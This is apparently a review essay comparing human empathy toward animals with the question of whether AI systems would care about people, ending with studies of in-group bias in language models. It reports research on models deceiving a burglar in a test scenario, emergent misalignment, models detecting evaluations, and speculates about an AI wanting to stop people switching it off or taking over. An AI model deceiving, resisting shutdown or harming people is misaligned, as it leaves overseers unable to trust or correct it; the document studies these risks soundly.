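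Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, tested this with photographs of 52 species: 47 animals (including humans), four plants and a fungus. They left out young animals, because infant features attract sympathy, and domestic species, because people may have bred them to be appealing. They also replaced some famous animals with less popular relatives, for example using the beluga instead of the bottlenose dolphin.

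Each rater saw 22 pairs of photographs online. For every pair, some raters chose the organism whose feelings or emotions they thought they could understand better, while the others chose whose life they would spare first if both were in danger of death. Miralles and colleagues call the first measure empathy and the second compassion. However, the first measures how well people believe they can take an organism's perspective and the second measures which organism they say they would save, so neither measures how much concern they feel.

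The researchers analysed answers from 2,347 European adults out of the 3,509 people who took part. They excluded people who gave incomplete answers or contradicted themselves when shown the same pair again.

A species' score is the share of its pairings in which raters chose it. Empathy scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.91 and were lower for species whose ancestors separated from ours longer ago, from about 6.7 million years ago for chimpanzees to 1.5 billion for plants. The scores stopped falling at about 611 million years of separation (95 per cent confidence interval 518 to 703 million). Scores for which species to save ranged from 0.08 to 0.79, fell more gradually and levelled off at about 565 million years (413 to 797 million). The two sets of scores correlated at r = .87, so they shared about three-quarters of their variation.

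Miralles and colleagues suggest that empathy levels off among organisms without a head, a front and a back, because viewers have nothing to match to a human body. They think the remaining empathy may come from recognising something as alive. But the scores could also level off because raters had to choose one species from each pair. Suppose raters feel no empathy for ten of the 52 species. Each of the ten would still be chosen in about half of its pairings with the other nine. Even if it were never chosen over the remaining 42, it would score about 0.09. A score of 0.12 is therefore weak evidence of any empathy.

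### Relatedness or resemblance?

Raters can't see from a photograph how long ago an animal's ancestors diverged from ours. Miralles and colleagues propose that they respond instead to visible features, such as eyes and limbs, and that closer relatives share more of these with us. On this account, human-like features trigger responses that evolved for dealing with other people, much as a cuckoo chick triggers parental behaviour that evolved for a bird's own young.

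Divergence time is only a rough substitute for likeness. The coelacanth, for example, looks like a fish but is more closely related to humans than to trout. Cases where relatedness and resemblance differ support the researchers' explanation. Starfish and their relatives, and sea squirts, are more closely related to us than insects are, but their strange body plans obscure this, and raters gave them empathy scores about as low as those of plants and fungi.

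The study would have been more convincing if people had also rated how human each species looked. Possidónio and colleagues (2019) included that rating in *Animal Images Database*, for which 509 Portuguese adults each judged 12 of 120 photographed animals. People felt more inclined to care for animals that they found cute or thought could feel and think. These correlations were at least moderate (.40 or more), but the paper does not list likeness to humans among the correlations of that size.

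This counts against likeness as the main cause, though not decisively. People rated 84 per cent of the animals as very unlike humans, and ratings that vary so little can't correlate strongly with anything. Likeness may also work indirectly, because people thought more human-like animals were better able to think.

Some species in the 52-species study did not fit the trend. Raters understood the tick about as well as they understood its relatives, but were far less willing to save it. They were much more willing to save the oak than other plants, although they didn't claim to understand its feelings. Miralles and colleagues suggest that people dislike the tick because it is a parasite, and value the oak for its size, long life, upright shape or symbolic importance.

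These explanations came after the results, and such explanations can easily be wrong. Great white sharks can also threaten people, for example, but raters were more willing to save the shark than its empathy score or relatedness to humans would predict. Perhaps size matters, since the oak and the shark are both large. Someone might also save an oak for the birds and insects that live in it. Whatever the reasons, people's decisions about what to save depend partly on what they know and believe about a species.

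The photographs left out most of that knowledge, along with movement and sound. A still picture of an octopus doesn't show it solving a problem. Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, says that people often feel more compassion for octopuses, bees and fish after learning about their intelligence, cooperation or parental care. If so, the 52-species study measured people's first impressions better than the limits of their concern.

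### A beaten man and a beaten dog

Vulnerability can matter more than likeness, as the Kayla experiment suggested. *Are People More Disturbed by Dog or Human Suffering?* (Levin, Arluke and Irvine, 2017) found a similar pattern when 256 American students read a fictional news report about a brutal beating. The victim was a one-year-old infant, a 30-year-old adult, a puppy or a six-year-old dog, according to Faunalytics' *Comparing Reactions To Human And Dog Suffering*.

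Of the four victims, students felt the most empathy for the infant and the least for the adult human. Age affected empathy for humans but not for dogs, perhaps because people think of a grown dog as dependent, much like a child. Levin and colleagues suggest that students expected the adult human to be able to get away.

Students felt most for the infant, less for either dog, and least for the adult human. Species therefore had opposite effects at the two ages, which can explain why it made no significant difference when averaged over both.

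The empathy measure may also have favoured the infant and the dogs. Students rated how sympathetic, softhearted, warm, compassionate, tender and moved they felt. Several of these words describe feelings people are more likely to have toward a puppy than toward a 30-year-old man. As with Kayla, the scores may partly reflect tenderness rather than sympathy for the injury.

### One human or a hundred dogs?

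People who feel more for a dog than for a man may still believe they should save the man. Wilks and Caviola (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, asked 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 American adults to imagine two sinking boats. None of the passengers could swim, and the participant could save only one boat. The table shows the choices when each boat had one passenger.

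| Choice | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Save the human rather than the dog | 35% | 85% |
| Save the dog | 28% | 8% |
| Can't decide | 37% | 7% |
| Save the human rather than the pig | 57% | 93% |
| Save the pig | 18% | 3% |
| Can't decide | 25% | 4% |

The number of animals also mattered. When there were 100 dogs on the other boat, 71 per cent of children saved the dogs, while 61 per cent of adults still saved the one human. (The paper's summary overstates this as "almost all" adults.) Some children may have just chosen the larger number, but the pattern remained when the researchers left out children who saved ten plates over a person, and it was also clear when the numbers were equal.

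In a second study, participants predicted what a man who always does the right thing would do. The children again put humans first much less than adults did, so their answers reflected more than which animals they liked.

Children and adults gave similar ratings for how intelligent humans, dogs and pigs are and for their ability to feel pain, sadness and fear, so beliefs about animals' minds can't explain why the two age groups chose so differently. Wilks and Caviola think people learn from their society that humans matter far more than animals. That is plausible, but the study tested nobody between young children and adults, and adults differ from children in many ways besides having absorbed more of their society's views. Children's choices also didn't clearly change between the ages of five and nine, so if children do learn this view, most of them probably learn it later.

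Familiarity with dogs may also matter. In the first study, children who regularly spent time with dogs prioritized humans over dogs less than other children did (d = 0.74), and the same was true for pigs (d = 0.47). In the smaller second study, neither difference was statistically significant. Possidónio and colleagues also found that pet owners reported more care for animals in general (d = 0.34). But families who like animals are more likely to get a dog, so living with one may not have made the children care more.

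### Is it the species or the mind?

Adults may save the human because humans can think, plan and talk, or simply because the human belongs to their own species. Favouring individuals because of their species is called speciesism. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) separated the two reasons with a story about magical snow that made some people and some monkeys very clever and others less clever. All of them were equally able to feel pain and could survive on their own. Children and adults in the United States and Spain then chose whom to save from a sinking boat.

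In the table, −1 would mean that everyone saved the person, and 1 that everyone saved the monkey. "Can't decide" counts as 0.

| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever person or less clever monkey | −0.77 | 0.12 | −0.71 | −0.27 |
| Clever person or equally clever monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Less clever person or clever monkey | −0.16 | 0.05 | −0.16 | 0.19 |
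| Clever person or even cleverer monkey | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

Adults preferred the person only slightly less when the monkey was just as clever, so intelligence can't be the main reason for the preference. But intelligence still mattered, because adults were almost evenly split when the monkey was cleverer. In *Humans first*, an earlier set of six studies with 2,217 participants, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) found that most people put humans first even when the animal was cleverer. How much weight people give to species therefore seems to depend on the scenario and the choice they are given.

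Some people don't always put humans first. When Spanish adults had to choose between saving one clever person and saving five equally clever monkeys, slightly more chose the monkeys.

*Humans first* also asked what members of other species ought to do. Many participants thought that every individual, human or not, should put its own species first. This resembles the loyalty people expect within human groups. Other participants seemed to think that humans are worth more, no matter who is choosing. People can therefore give the same answer about a sinking boat out of loyalty or because of a belief about human worth.

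Some of the attitudes behind prejudice against human out-groups may also affect how much people care about animals. *Liking but devaluing animals* (Caviola and Capraro, 2020) cites research that links valuing humans above animals to social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others. People who score higher on this also tend to be more racist and sexist. These correlations don't show that everyone who values humans above animals is prejudiced, or that a preference for hierarchy causes people to value humans more.

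### Animals as food

Wilks and Caviola chose dogs and pigs because the two are similar in size, behaviour and intelligence, but Americans keep dogs as pets and eat pigs. Both children and adults favoured humans over pigs more strongly than they favoured humans over dogs. They also thought pigs were less intelligent and less able to feel than dogs. People may find it acceptable to eat pigs because they hold this view, or they may hold it because they eat pigs.

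Most people enjoy meat but dislike harming animals, and this conflict causes a discomfort that psychologists call cognitive dissonance. In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues argue that people ease this discomfort by seeing less of a mind in the animals they eat. Believing this about a cow would make the harm seem smaller and the meal easier to enjoy.

In their first study, 63 Australian students who ate meat rated 32 animals on mental capacities such as fear, pain, memory and planning. The more willing they were to eat an animal, the less of a mind they thought it had (r = −.42). *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found almost the same correlation (−.45) among 959 American meat eaters. Despite having 15 times as many people, the second estimate was hardly more precise (95 per cent confidence interval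 −.69 to −.12), because the correlation compares averages for only 32 animals. A better estimate would need more animals. Jacobs and colleagues note that Possidónio and colleagues found no such link in a larger collection of animals, which contained many mammals and birds.

A correlation also can't show which belief came first, so in a second study Bastian and colleagues changed only what people knew about an animal's future. Sixty-six meat eaters read about a cow and a sheep, shown in similar pictures standing in grass. One would move to another field and eat grass, and the other would go to an abattoir and become meat. On average, participants rated the mental capacities of the animal that would become meat at 4.08 out of 7, compared with 4.30 for the other (d = 0.40). Jacobs and colleagues found a slightly smaller difference, 4.66 against 4.81 (d = 0.30).

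In both the original study and the replication, participants always rated the grazing animal first. This is a weakness, because they may just have given lower ratings to whichever animal came second.

Bastian and colleagues' third study helps rule this out. Participants rated a cow or a sheep, did an unrelated task for about 20 minutes, and then wrote an essay about how beef or lamb gets to the supermarket. A plate of roast meat and a bowl of apples stood in front of them. Half the participants expected to taste the meat and the other half an apple. While the experimenter fetched plates, everyone rated the animal whose meat they had written about.

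Among the 120 people who completed the study, ratings in the meat group fell from 4.31 to 4.03. Ratings hardly changed (4.40 to 4.38) in the apple group, which had also rated a second animal and written the essay, so a general decline in ratings doesn't explain the result. Participants who lowered their ratings more also reported slightly less negative emotion (r = −.19), as one would expect if the change in belief relieved discomfort.

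This is the best evidence that expecting to eat meat changes what people believe about animals, but Jacobs and colleagues didn't try to replicate it. An earlier experiment, reported in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian, 2010), points in the same direction. Participants ate either dried beef or dried nuts, and those who ate the beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals and gave a cow lower moral status. Eating beef only indirectly affected how much of a mind they thought the cow had.

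### How far does concern protect animals?

The changes in these experiments were small, between 0.15 and 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. Even after reading about the abattoir, the average participant in the replication rated the animal's mental capacities above the middle of the scale. Most meat eaters therefore seem to accept that cows have minds but still eat beef.

People also avoid the conflict in other ways. They buy "pork" without thinking of a pig, and Jacobs and colleagues cite research in which people defended eating meat as natural, normal, necessary and nice. Bastian and colleagues suggest that after years of eating meat, many people stop feeling any conflict. Someone who has never visited a slaughterhouse may rarely have a reason to think about it.

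Animals also lack much of what protects people from one another. Someone who mistreats a neighbour may lose that neighbour's help or face retaliation. A pig can't withhold a favour or damage anyone's reputation, so how people treat it depends almost entirely on whether they care about it, or on laws made by people who do.

People can care strongly about living things that are not much like them. They feel for a beaten dog, and some would save an oak before an animal. But this concern seems to protect animals much less when people benefit from harming them. If this is a guide to how more powerful AI systems would treat humans, then it matters what those systems would gain from harming people, as well as how similar they would be to us.

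We can learn little about this from the pictures of 52 species and the sinking boats, because the people choosing gained nothing from an animal's death. A better test would let participants pay more for meat from animals that had suffered less, and vary both the price and the species. This would measure how much people will pay to reduce a pig's suffering compared with that of an animal they find more appealing.

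## Would an AI system have the mechanisms that produce human empathy?

People feel for an injured dog even though they gain nothing from it, so something in human nature or upbringing must produce the feeling. Whether an AI system would have anything similar depends on what produces it in people.

Biologists look for two kinds of cause, which de Waal (2008) calls ultimate and proximate. The ultimate cause of a behaviour is the benefit that led natural selection to favour it. The proximate cause is the situation that triggers it and the mechanism that makes it possible. A father gets up at night for his crying baby because the crying upsets him, whether or not he is thinking about his descendants. An AI system has no evolutionary history like ours, so we have no reason to expect it to develop a mechanism like the father's on its own. But designers might build one, or training on human writing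 might produce one.

### Kin, infants and bodies

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection should favour helping a relative at one's own expense:

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper can expect to lose by helping, b is the number the recipient can expect to gain, and r is how closely the two are related. Suppose a woman gives up resources that would have let her raise one more child, and her full sister raises three more as a result. Full siblings have an r of 0.5, so rb is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. This is greater than c, which is 1, so genes that lead women to give this kind of help should spread. First cousins have an r of 0.125, so for the same help to a cousin rb is only 0.375, and selection should work against it.

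*Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats kin selection as one of two main origins of human empathy, because early humans lived mostly among people who shared their genes. A commenter objected that the relatedness between two random members of a hunter-gatherer band was probably only 1 or 2 per cent. Kin selection would then favour helping only if the recipient gained 50 to 100 times what the helper lost. The author replied that cooperation probably began among kin and later became more general. That may be right, but it means kin selection explains love of family much better than concern for strangers.

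An AI system has no genes and no family. Hamilton's rule describes what natural selection favours, so it would apply to AI systems only if they reproduced and competed, and those that helped their copies ended up with more copies. At present, developers decide which models to copy. Two copies of the same model could be compared to identical twins, with an r of 1, but so far the rule gives no reason to expect them to make sacrifices for each other.

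Batson's explanation, that concern for strangers grew out of care for infants, doesn't require strangers to be relatives. Good evidence also suggests that parental care has its own mechanisms in the brain. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also writes about neuroscience, notes in the comments on *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that mice have particular hormones and groups of brain cells for looking after their young. If an AI had a similar drive, people might benefit from it, because they would be vulnerable compared with a very capable AI. But an AI has no infants, and ordinary training gives it no such drive, except for whatever it learns from parents' writing.

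The perception-action model describes the proximate cause of empathy. According to Preston and de Waal (2002), perceiving another's state activates the observer's own representation of that state, which then activates responses in the observer's body. For example, seeing a friend trap a finger in a car door makes someone think of a trapped finger, and the thought raises his pulse and makes him pull back his own hand. De Waal and Preston add, in a 2017 review quoted by Bownds (2017) in *Mammalian empathy*, that past experience can increase both empathy and accuracy. The studies of shared experience support an increase in concern but not in accuracy. Brain scans also suggest that most people represent their own pain rather differently from other people's.

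In the perception-action model of empathy, perceiving someone's state activates the observer's own representation of that state, which then triggers a bodily response. A language model could complete the first step without the second. It can represent the pain of a trapped finger well enough to predict what the injured person will say, but it has no body to respond with. For that representation to play the role that empathy plays in people, training would have to link it to the system's behavior.

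### Does empathy come free with learning?

Some researchers think the link could form without anyone designing it. Millidge (2023) argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that empathy is a side effect of how brains learn.

The brain gets only a few basic rewards and punishments, such as food and pain, but has to judge many situations it has never been in. It therefore learns a reward model, which estimates how good or bad a situation is from the brain's description of it. A brain that kept completely separate concepts for "I burn my hand" and "Ahmed burns his hand" would need at least twice the storage and twice the experience to learn from, so the brain's descriptions of the two situations overlap. Once the reward model has learned that the first situation is very bad, it will tend to rate the second as somewhat bad too, even if the brain gets rewards only for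 its own comfort.

This would explain why similarity matters, because the more another person resembles the observer, the more the two descriptions overlap. Millidge cites evidence that people empathise more with in-groups and with closely related species. Overlap alone can't explain why people enjoy a rival's pain, so Millidge adds a second stage in which the brain adjusts the first response. In a study of Israeli and Palestinian adolescents, the brain at first responded similarly to the suffering of in-group and out-group members. The response then fell for the out-group and rose for the in-group.

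Millidge draws some hope from this. An AI trained on human writing and given human tasks might represent people's experiences much as it represents its own, and so come to care about people a little. But it would also run in a data centre, without a body, and its developers could copy it. Another AI would share all these features, so the first AI's states should overlap more with that AI's than with any human's. By the same reasoning, an AI with this kind of empathy should feel more for other AIs than for us.

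In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that the brain would soon correct the error. Tofu and feta look alike, but loving tofu doesn't make an adult like feta. A child who loves tofu and has never seen feta might expect to enjoy it, but only until the first bite. Similarly, a person who watches Ahmed eat tofu tastes nothing and stays hungry, so their reward model learns to rate Ahmed's meals differently from their own.

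Suppose the reward model rates a burn to the observer's own hand at −10 and, because of the overlap, rates a burn to Ahmed's hand at −6. The observer feels no pain when Ahmed burns his hand, so the correct rating is 0. If each burn Ahmed suffers removes 30 per cent of the remaining error, the rating will be −4.2 after one burn, about −1 after five and −0.2 after ten. The observer can stay just as afraid of burning his own hand, because his brain's description of a burn includes whose hand it was.

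Byrnes accepts that the descriptions overlap and that people often simulate what others feel, but he denies that this is enough to make anyone want to help. A commenter gives the example of a player who comes from behind to win a game and enjoys imagining the opponent's dismay.

Adults still flinch when they see someone punched in the stomach, even though the punch never lands on them. Byrnes argues that flinching takes almost no effort, so if one sudden movement in 50 is a real threat, it is worth tensing every time, and the brain should learn only slowly from false alarms. This could explain why people wince, but not why they completely change their lives for someone else.

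Other commenters suggest that kindness starts as self-interest and becomes a habit, because children depend on the people around them. Byrnes replies that childhood habits need not last, since he never drove as a child but started as soon as he was old enough. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks moral rules are different. People may come to believe that theft is wrong because others teach it in moral terms, and because someone with real principles is easier to trust than someone who is honest only for convenience. Byrnes attributes such beliefs to an innate drive to follow the norms of people one admires. On either view, an AI would need something that made it keep following a rule after the rule stopped being useful.

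Millidge and Byrnes disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest, since both think that human empathy needs more than overlapping concepts. Millidge told Byrnes that people do lose some empathy with experience, and that the brain probably turns the remaining signal into a reward or a punishment depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy.

Byrnes's argument is convincing for brains, which keep learning throughout life. It is less convincing for an AI whose developers stop training it before release, because any accidental empathy that survived training would remain. But nobody could rely on such an accident, and further training might remove the empathy.

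### A drive with a friend-or-enemy setting

If learning removes accidental empathy, something must preserve real empathy. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes that an innate circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem does this. These are two old parts of the brain that control basic drives such as hunger.

Simple detectors respond to cues such as faces and voices, and signal that the brain is thinking about a person. For a fraction of a second, the brain then stops attending to the state of its own body, so any feeling active at that moment belongs to its picture of the other person. The reaction that follows depends on where that person falls on a scale from friend to enemy. A friend's pleasure feels good and their distress feels bad, and the reverse is true for an enemy. The reaction is stronger when the person seems important.

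Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, calls the friendly version "Sympathy Reward". Unlike in Millidge's spillover, the reward is real, so the brain has no error to correct. Byrnes compares this to the fear of spiders. The innate alarm responds to the thought that a spider is nearby as well as to the sight of one. If it responded only to the sight, people would soon learn to solve the problem by closing their eyes. In the same way, the thought of a friend's suffering can hurt even when the friend is far away.

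Like personal distress, this drive can lead people to look away from suffering, decide that the victim is fine or come to see him as an enemy. Byrnes thinks one reason people don't always look away is that they like to imagine others admiring their compassion.

This account explains schadenfreude better than spillover does, but it is speculative. Nobody has found the circuit, and Byrnes says he is less confident of it than of its ingredients. A setting that can flip could explain almost any result after the fact, so to test the account, researchers would need to predict when the setting flips.

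Byrnes also doubts that similarity itself causes concern. Dogs can be friendly to humans and goats, which look, sound and smell quite different from dogs. He thinks people care about elephants because of their faces and the way they move. He also thinks the brain's face detector may respond to little more than three dark blobs in an upside-down triangle. The Kayla experiment fits this view, but the experiments with matching coin flips fit it less well. A match might still increase concern indirectly, by moving a stranger towards the friend end of the setting.

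If Byrnes is right, people's safety would depend on whether an AI had such a drive and classed them as friends. Being unlike the AI wouldn't by itself put them in danger. Designers could in principle attach the drive to anything, and Byrnes thinks it would be easy to build an AI that found cockroaches adorable and kittens disgusting. He is more worried that social emotions can't be separated, so that removing envy, for example, would damage the rest.

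### Does imitating a caring person make a model care?

Language models learn differently from the brains in this dispute. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of mostly human writing. After this training, the model has still never eaten or been burned, so it has no rewards of its own to extend to others. Developers then train it to answer as a helpful assistant. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, describes the result with a "persona selection model". Roughly, a language model can simulate many characters, and the traits of one of them, the assistant, largely determine how the system behaves. Anthropic reports in a summary of the idea that human-like behaviour seems to be the default and that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

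*Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?* argues that such a system only imitates caring, and that the imitation would fail in new conditions. The essay compares the system to an actor who spends a week copying a man whose parent is gravely ill. Both seem equally upset until a doctor offers to cure the parent for $100,000. The son pays at once, but the actor refuses because it isn't his parent. Similarly, a model might seem caring in every conversation its developers have checked and still discard people once it had the power to.

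The essay also gives the example of an owner who takes a pet to the vet. The animal can't understand this help and may resent it, so something trained only to appear caring would have no reason to give it. A commenter replied that parents help small children in this way all the time. Human writing is full of such cases, so a good imitator could learn from them.

The actor is also a poor analogy because he has his own interests to return to. As the commenter points out, a model that has only learned to predict text has no settled character behind the one it is producing, so when it writes as an internet troll, there is no kinder self underneath. Imitating someone across enough situations may also require copying whatever produces their behaviour. A model that had learned only which comforting phrases go with which misfortunes would predict badly when something unusual happened. Representing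 a woman's generosity helps a model predict how she acts across many different stories.

Some evidence suggests that models store traits in this general way. A model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, sometimes behaves badly in unrelated conversations too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features inside a model that seem to represent a misaligned character. The researchers could steer the model towards or away from misbehaviour by adjusting these features.

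This supports the view that imitation copies dispositions, but if a little training can replace a good character with a bad one, a model that copied human kindness faithfully might still lose it easily. Developers also train current models on mathematics, coding and long tasks, and this training rewards results whether or not a kind person would have reached them in the same way. A commenter on *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence) notes that the problem isn't limited to language models, because nobody knows how to make any agent much smarter without breaking some of what made it safe.

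Asking a model whether it cares won't settle the question. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compares the traits that models report with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology, such as a card game that measures risk-taking, and finds that the two don't match. A better test would put a model in an unfamiliar situation where kindness puts it at a disadvantage. According to the essay, nobody can run the most important test, which would give an AI a real chance to take over the world. Commenters replied that if caring breaks down in new conditions, it should start to do so well before an AI has that chance, for example when agents have a lot of freedom in an elaborate video game. Such tests are difficult because current models often detect that they are being tested.

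Kind words are weak evidence of how an AI system would behave with much more power, so the imitation argument is sound on that point. It is less convincing as proof that different origins lead to different behaviour, because a system doesn't need to have evolved among kin, or to feel anything, to protect people reliably. However, nobody has shown that today's training produces such a system.

If models copy human dispositions, they should copy our biases along with our kindness. A model that copies our loyalty to our own group could speak as a human would and treat humanity as "us". It could also imitate that loyalty accurately but apply it to other AI systems, which would make people the out-group. We can't tell from theory alone which to expect.

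### Training a model to treat itself and others alike

Developers could try to create the overlap directly instead of hoping that empathy appears. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) reported an early attempt in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. They were inspired by studies in which unusually altruistic people showed more overlap between their responses to their own pain and to other people's, while people with psychopathic traits showed less.

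Researchers gave a language model pairs of prompts that differed only in who was involved. In one scenario, the model wanted to steal an object and had to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob wanted to steal the object and the model had to suggest a room to him. The researchers measured how much the model's internal activity differed between the two prompts, then adjusted the model to reduce that difference.

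To test the effect, the researchers told the model that it was in a house with a burglar called Bob, that it wanted to steal an expensive object, and which room held the object. Bob then asked where the object was. The researchers counted an answer as deceptive if it sent Bob to the room with the cheap object. They trained each model five times and tested each version on 250 examples. The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers.

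| Model | Before training | When told to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The models' scores on a general ability test hardly changed or fell slightly. A workshop version of the paper reports a different fall for the Mistral model, from 95.2 to 15.9 per cent, so the starting rate evidently depended on details of the set-up.

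Carauleanu and colleagues also tested the trained models on new scenarios. In a treasure hunt with a rival, the two larger models stopped deceiving him, but the smallest still did 99.7 per cent of the time. In a story about escaping from a locked room, the smallest model's deception rate fell only from 98.8 to 59.2 per cent, while the larger models became almost completely honest. The researchers also trained simple agents to play a game in which one could lead the other into a trap. Training for overlap made the deceptive agent behave much more like an honest one.

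These large effects are weak evidence of anything like empathy. The training prompts closely resembled the main test. An honest answer to Bob is the same answer the model would give itself, so training the model to represent the two prompts similarly comes close to teaching it what to say. Results in the new scenarios show that the larger models learned something broader, though those scenarios also involved a choice between helping and misleading a rival. Honesty also isn't the same as concern for others, since the honest model in the main test helps a burglar find the valuables.

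Critics on LessWrong also objected that too much overlap between self and other would make an assistant useless, because an assistant asked for a sandwich should make one for the user and not for itself. After training, the two smaller models still always answered correctly when asked where Bob believed an object was, and the largest was right 95 per cent of the time. So the training hadn't erased the difference between self and other, at least in this simple test.

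Critics also doubt that the overlap would last. A capable AI would still know that it wasn't Bob, and later training or its own reflection might undo the change. Byrnes's tofu and feta example makes the same point, that learning should restore any useful distinction. Supporters answer that the method changes how a model represents others, rather than rewarding good behaviour that a deceptive system could fake. Carauleanu and colleagues hoped to test it on models that hide their aims over long periods, but no such test seems to have been published.

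### AI as our child, and people as its animals

People often think about future AI systems by analogy with familiar relationships. Some hope that AI will treat us as children treat their parents, and others fear that it will treat us as we treat animals. These analogies are useful only if the causes of the familiar behaviour are also present in AI systems.

| What shapes human behaviour | Would it carry over to an AI? |
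|---|---|
| Children share genes with their parents and siblings | No |
| Children depend on their parents for years | Partly: AI depends on its developers, but this needn't produce affection |
| Societies teach gratitude to parents | Perhaps, through human writing |
| People are far more powerful than animals | Yes, if AI becomes much more capable than people |
| People gain from using animals | Depends on the AI's goals |
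| People respond to cute faces and helplessness | Perhaps, through human writing or deliberate design |

*Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the first analogy fails. Nearly all mammals and birds care for their young, but the young care for their parents in only a few species. Humans have unusually long childhoods and live in groups where grown children can help raise their siblings and grandparents can pass on knowledge. People who looked after their parents therefore often helped their own relatives too. None of this is likely to be true of an AI.

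The page is persuasive about evolution but says less about human writing, which often expresses gratitude towards parents. It argues that an AI would probably pick up only a distorted version of this feeling, and that this could be terrible. For example, an AI might keep people alive against their will because it cared more about preserving them than about what they wanted. That is a real risk, but the page doesn't show that it is the likely outcome, and the human-like behaviour of current models is some evidence that training can copy more than fragments. Even an accurate copy might not be enough, because many people who love their parents still rarely visit them.

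More of the causes carry over in the second analogy. People might be as unable to retaliate against a much more powerful AI as animals are against us. The AI wouldn't want meat, but it might want land or electricity, or to stop people from switching it off. The way people have treated animals is therefore a fair warning about what can happen when one side has most of the power and something to gain.

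But an AI might treat people better or worse than a farmer treats animals. It might lack the sympathy that makes people rescue dogs, though it would also lack the appetite that makes them eat pigs. Unlike animals, people can decide how to train the AI and test it before they give it much power. Barnett suggests that if slaughtering animals became illegal and taboo, most people would eventually believe it was wrong. An AI might similarly learn to treat harming people as wrong, but developers would have to check that it still did so when it could gain from the harm and nobody could punish it.

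## Do current AI systems favour other AI systems over people?

Researchers have begun to test whether language models side with people or with other AI systems, using experiments adapted from psychology.

Reports of "in-group bias" in AI can refer to three different behaviours. A model may repeat the biases of human groups, for example by writing warmly about Americans when it speaks as an American. It may favour whatever group an experimenter assigns it to, such as Team Blue. Or it may favour AI systems over people. A model could do the first two and still treat people and AI systems the same way.

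### Human biases in what models write

Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) gave models short accounts of people's experiences and asked how strongly each person felt a particular emotion. They assigned a race, nationality or religion to both the model and the person. The models predicted stronger emotions when the two groups matched. This resembles intergroup empathy bias, but predicting what someone feels is closer to perspective taking than to concern. The models were also playing human characters, so they may have been predicting, perhaps correctly, how a biased person would answer.

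In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025), 77 models completed sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". The models tended to praise in-groups and disparage out-groups, much as people do. Tech Policy Press's *New research finds large language models exhibit social identity bias* reports similar biases among chatbot users, whose sentences about in-groups were 86 per cent more likely to be positive and whose sentences about out-groups were 158 per cent more likely to be negative.

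Models tuned with human feedback were less hostile to out-groups, while further training on partisan writing made models about five times more hostile. These findings all concern divisions between people. The "we" in a model's sentence presumably refers to a group of humans most of the time, since humans wrote most of the text the model learned from.

### Loyalty to an invented group

*Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) tested whether models also favour their own group when the groups are meaningless. It simulated societies of 20 agents, half labelled Kappa and half Tilon. On each of 500 turns, an agent met a randomly chosen peer and could, for example, compliment, criticise or cooperate with it. The simulation scored each agent's trust in every other agent from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5. When agents couldn't see one another's labels, trust was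 about the same within and between groups. When they could, trust ended up higher within groups for all six models, by 0.014 to 0.100.

The agents mostly just directed more of their friendly actions at their own group, without becoming more hostile overall. Someone who only counted how often agents cooperated or criticised would therefore have missed the bias.

Scarcity can make human groups more aggressive, but when Lee limited each agent to two cooperative acts in every ten of its turns, the trust gap shrank in all six models. The limit also removed the quickest way to build trust, though, so this result doesn't show that models respond to scarcity differently from people.

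A model can also favour an identity it has been given, even when that identity is false. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave chatbots lists of good and bad words and had them write one of two model names beside each. On its public website, GPT-4o matched the words in its own favour 90 per cent of the time against Claude and 98 per cent against Gemini. Through OpenAI's programming interface, where the model apparently couldn't identify itself, the figures were close to chance, at 51 and 53 per cent. When the researchers told GPT-4o it was Gemini, it favoured GPT over Gemini only 0.2 per cent of the time.

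GPT-4o therefore seems to associate "me" with good things, whichever system "me" refers to. Lehr and colleagues argue that this is more than role-play, because telling models to be neutral didn't remove the preference. That argument is fairly weak, since a model that is playing a role can also fail to follow an instruction to be neutral. The result also doesn't show a preference for AI over people, because the rivals were other AI systems.

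Resemblance can have a similar effect without any team label. In *Truth or Tribe* (2026), agents with assigned personalities received answers from two peers and accepted wrong answers more often from the one that resembled them.

### What if generosity has a cost?

In a separate paper from September 2026, Lee reported a human-like bias when models in arbitrary groups made a single decision about sharing. But those models did not have to give up anything to favour someone, as Chen (2026) points out in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, and neither did Tajfel's schoolboys.

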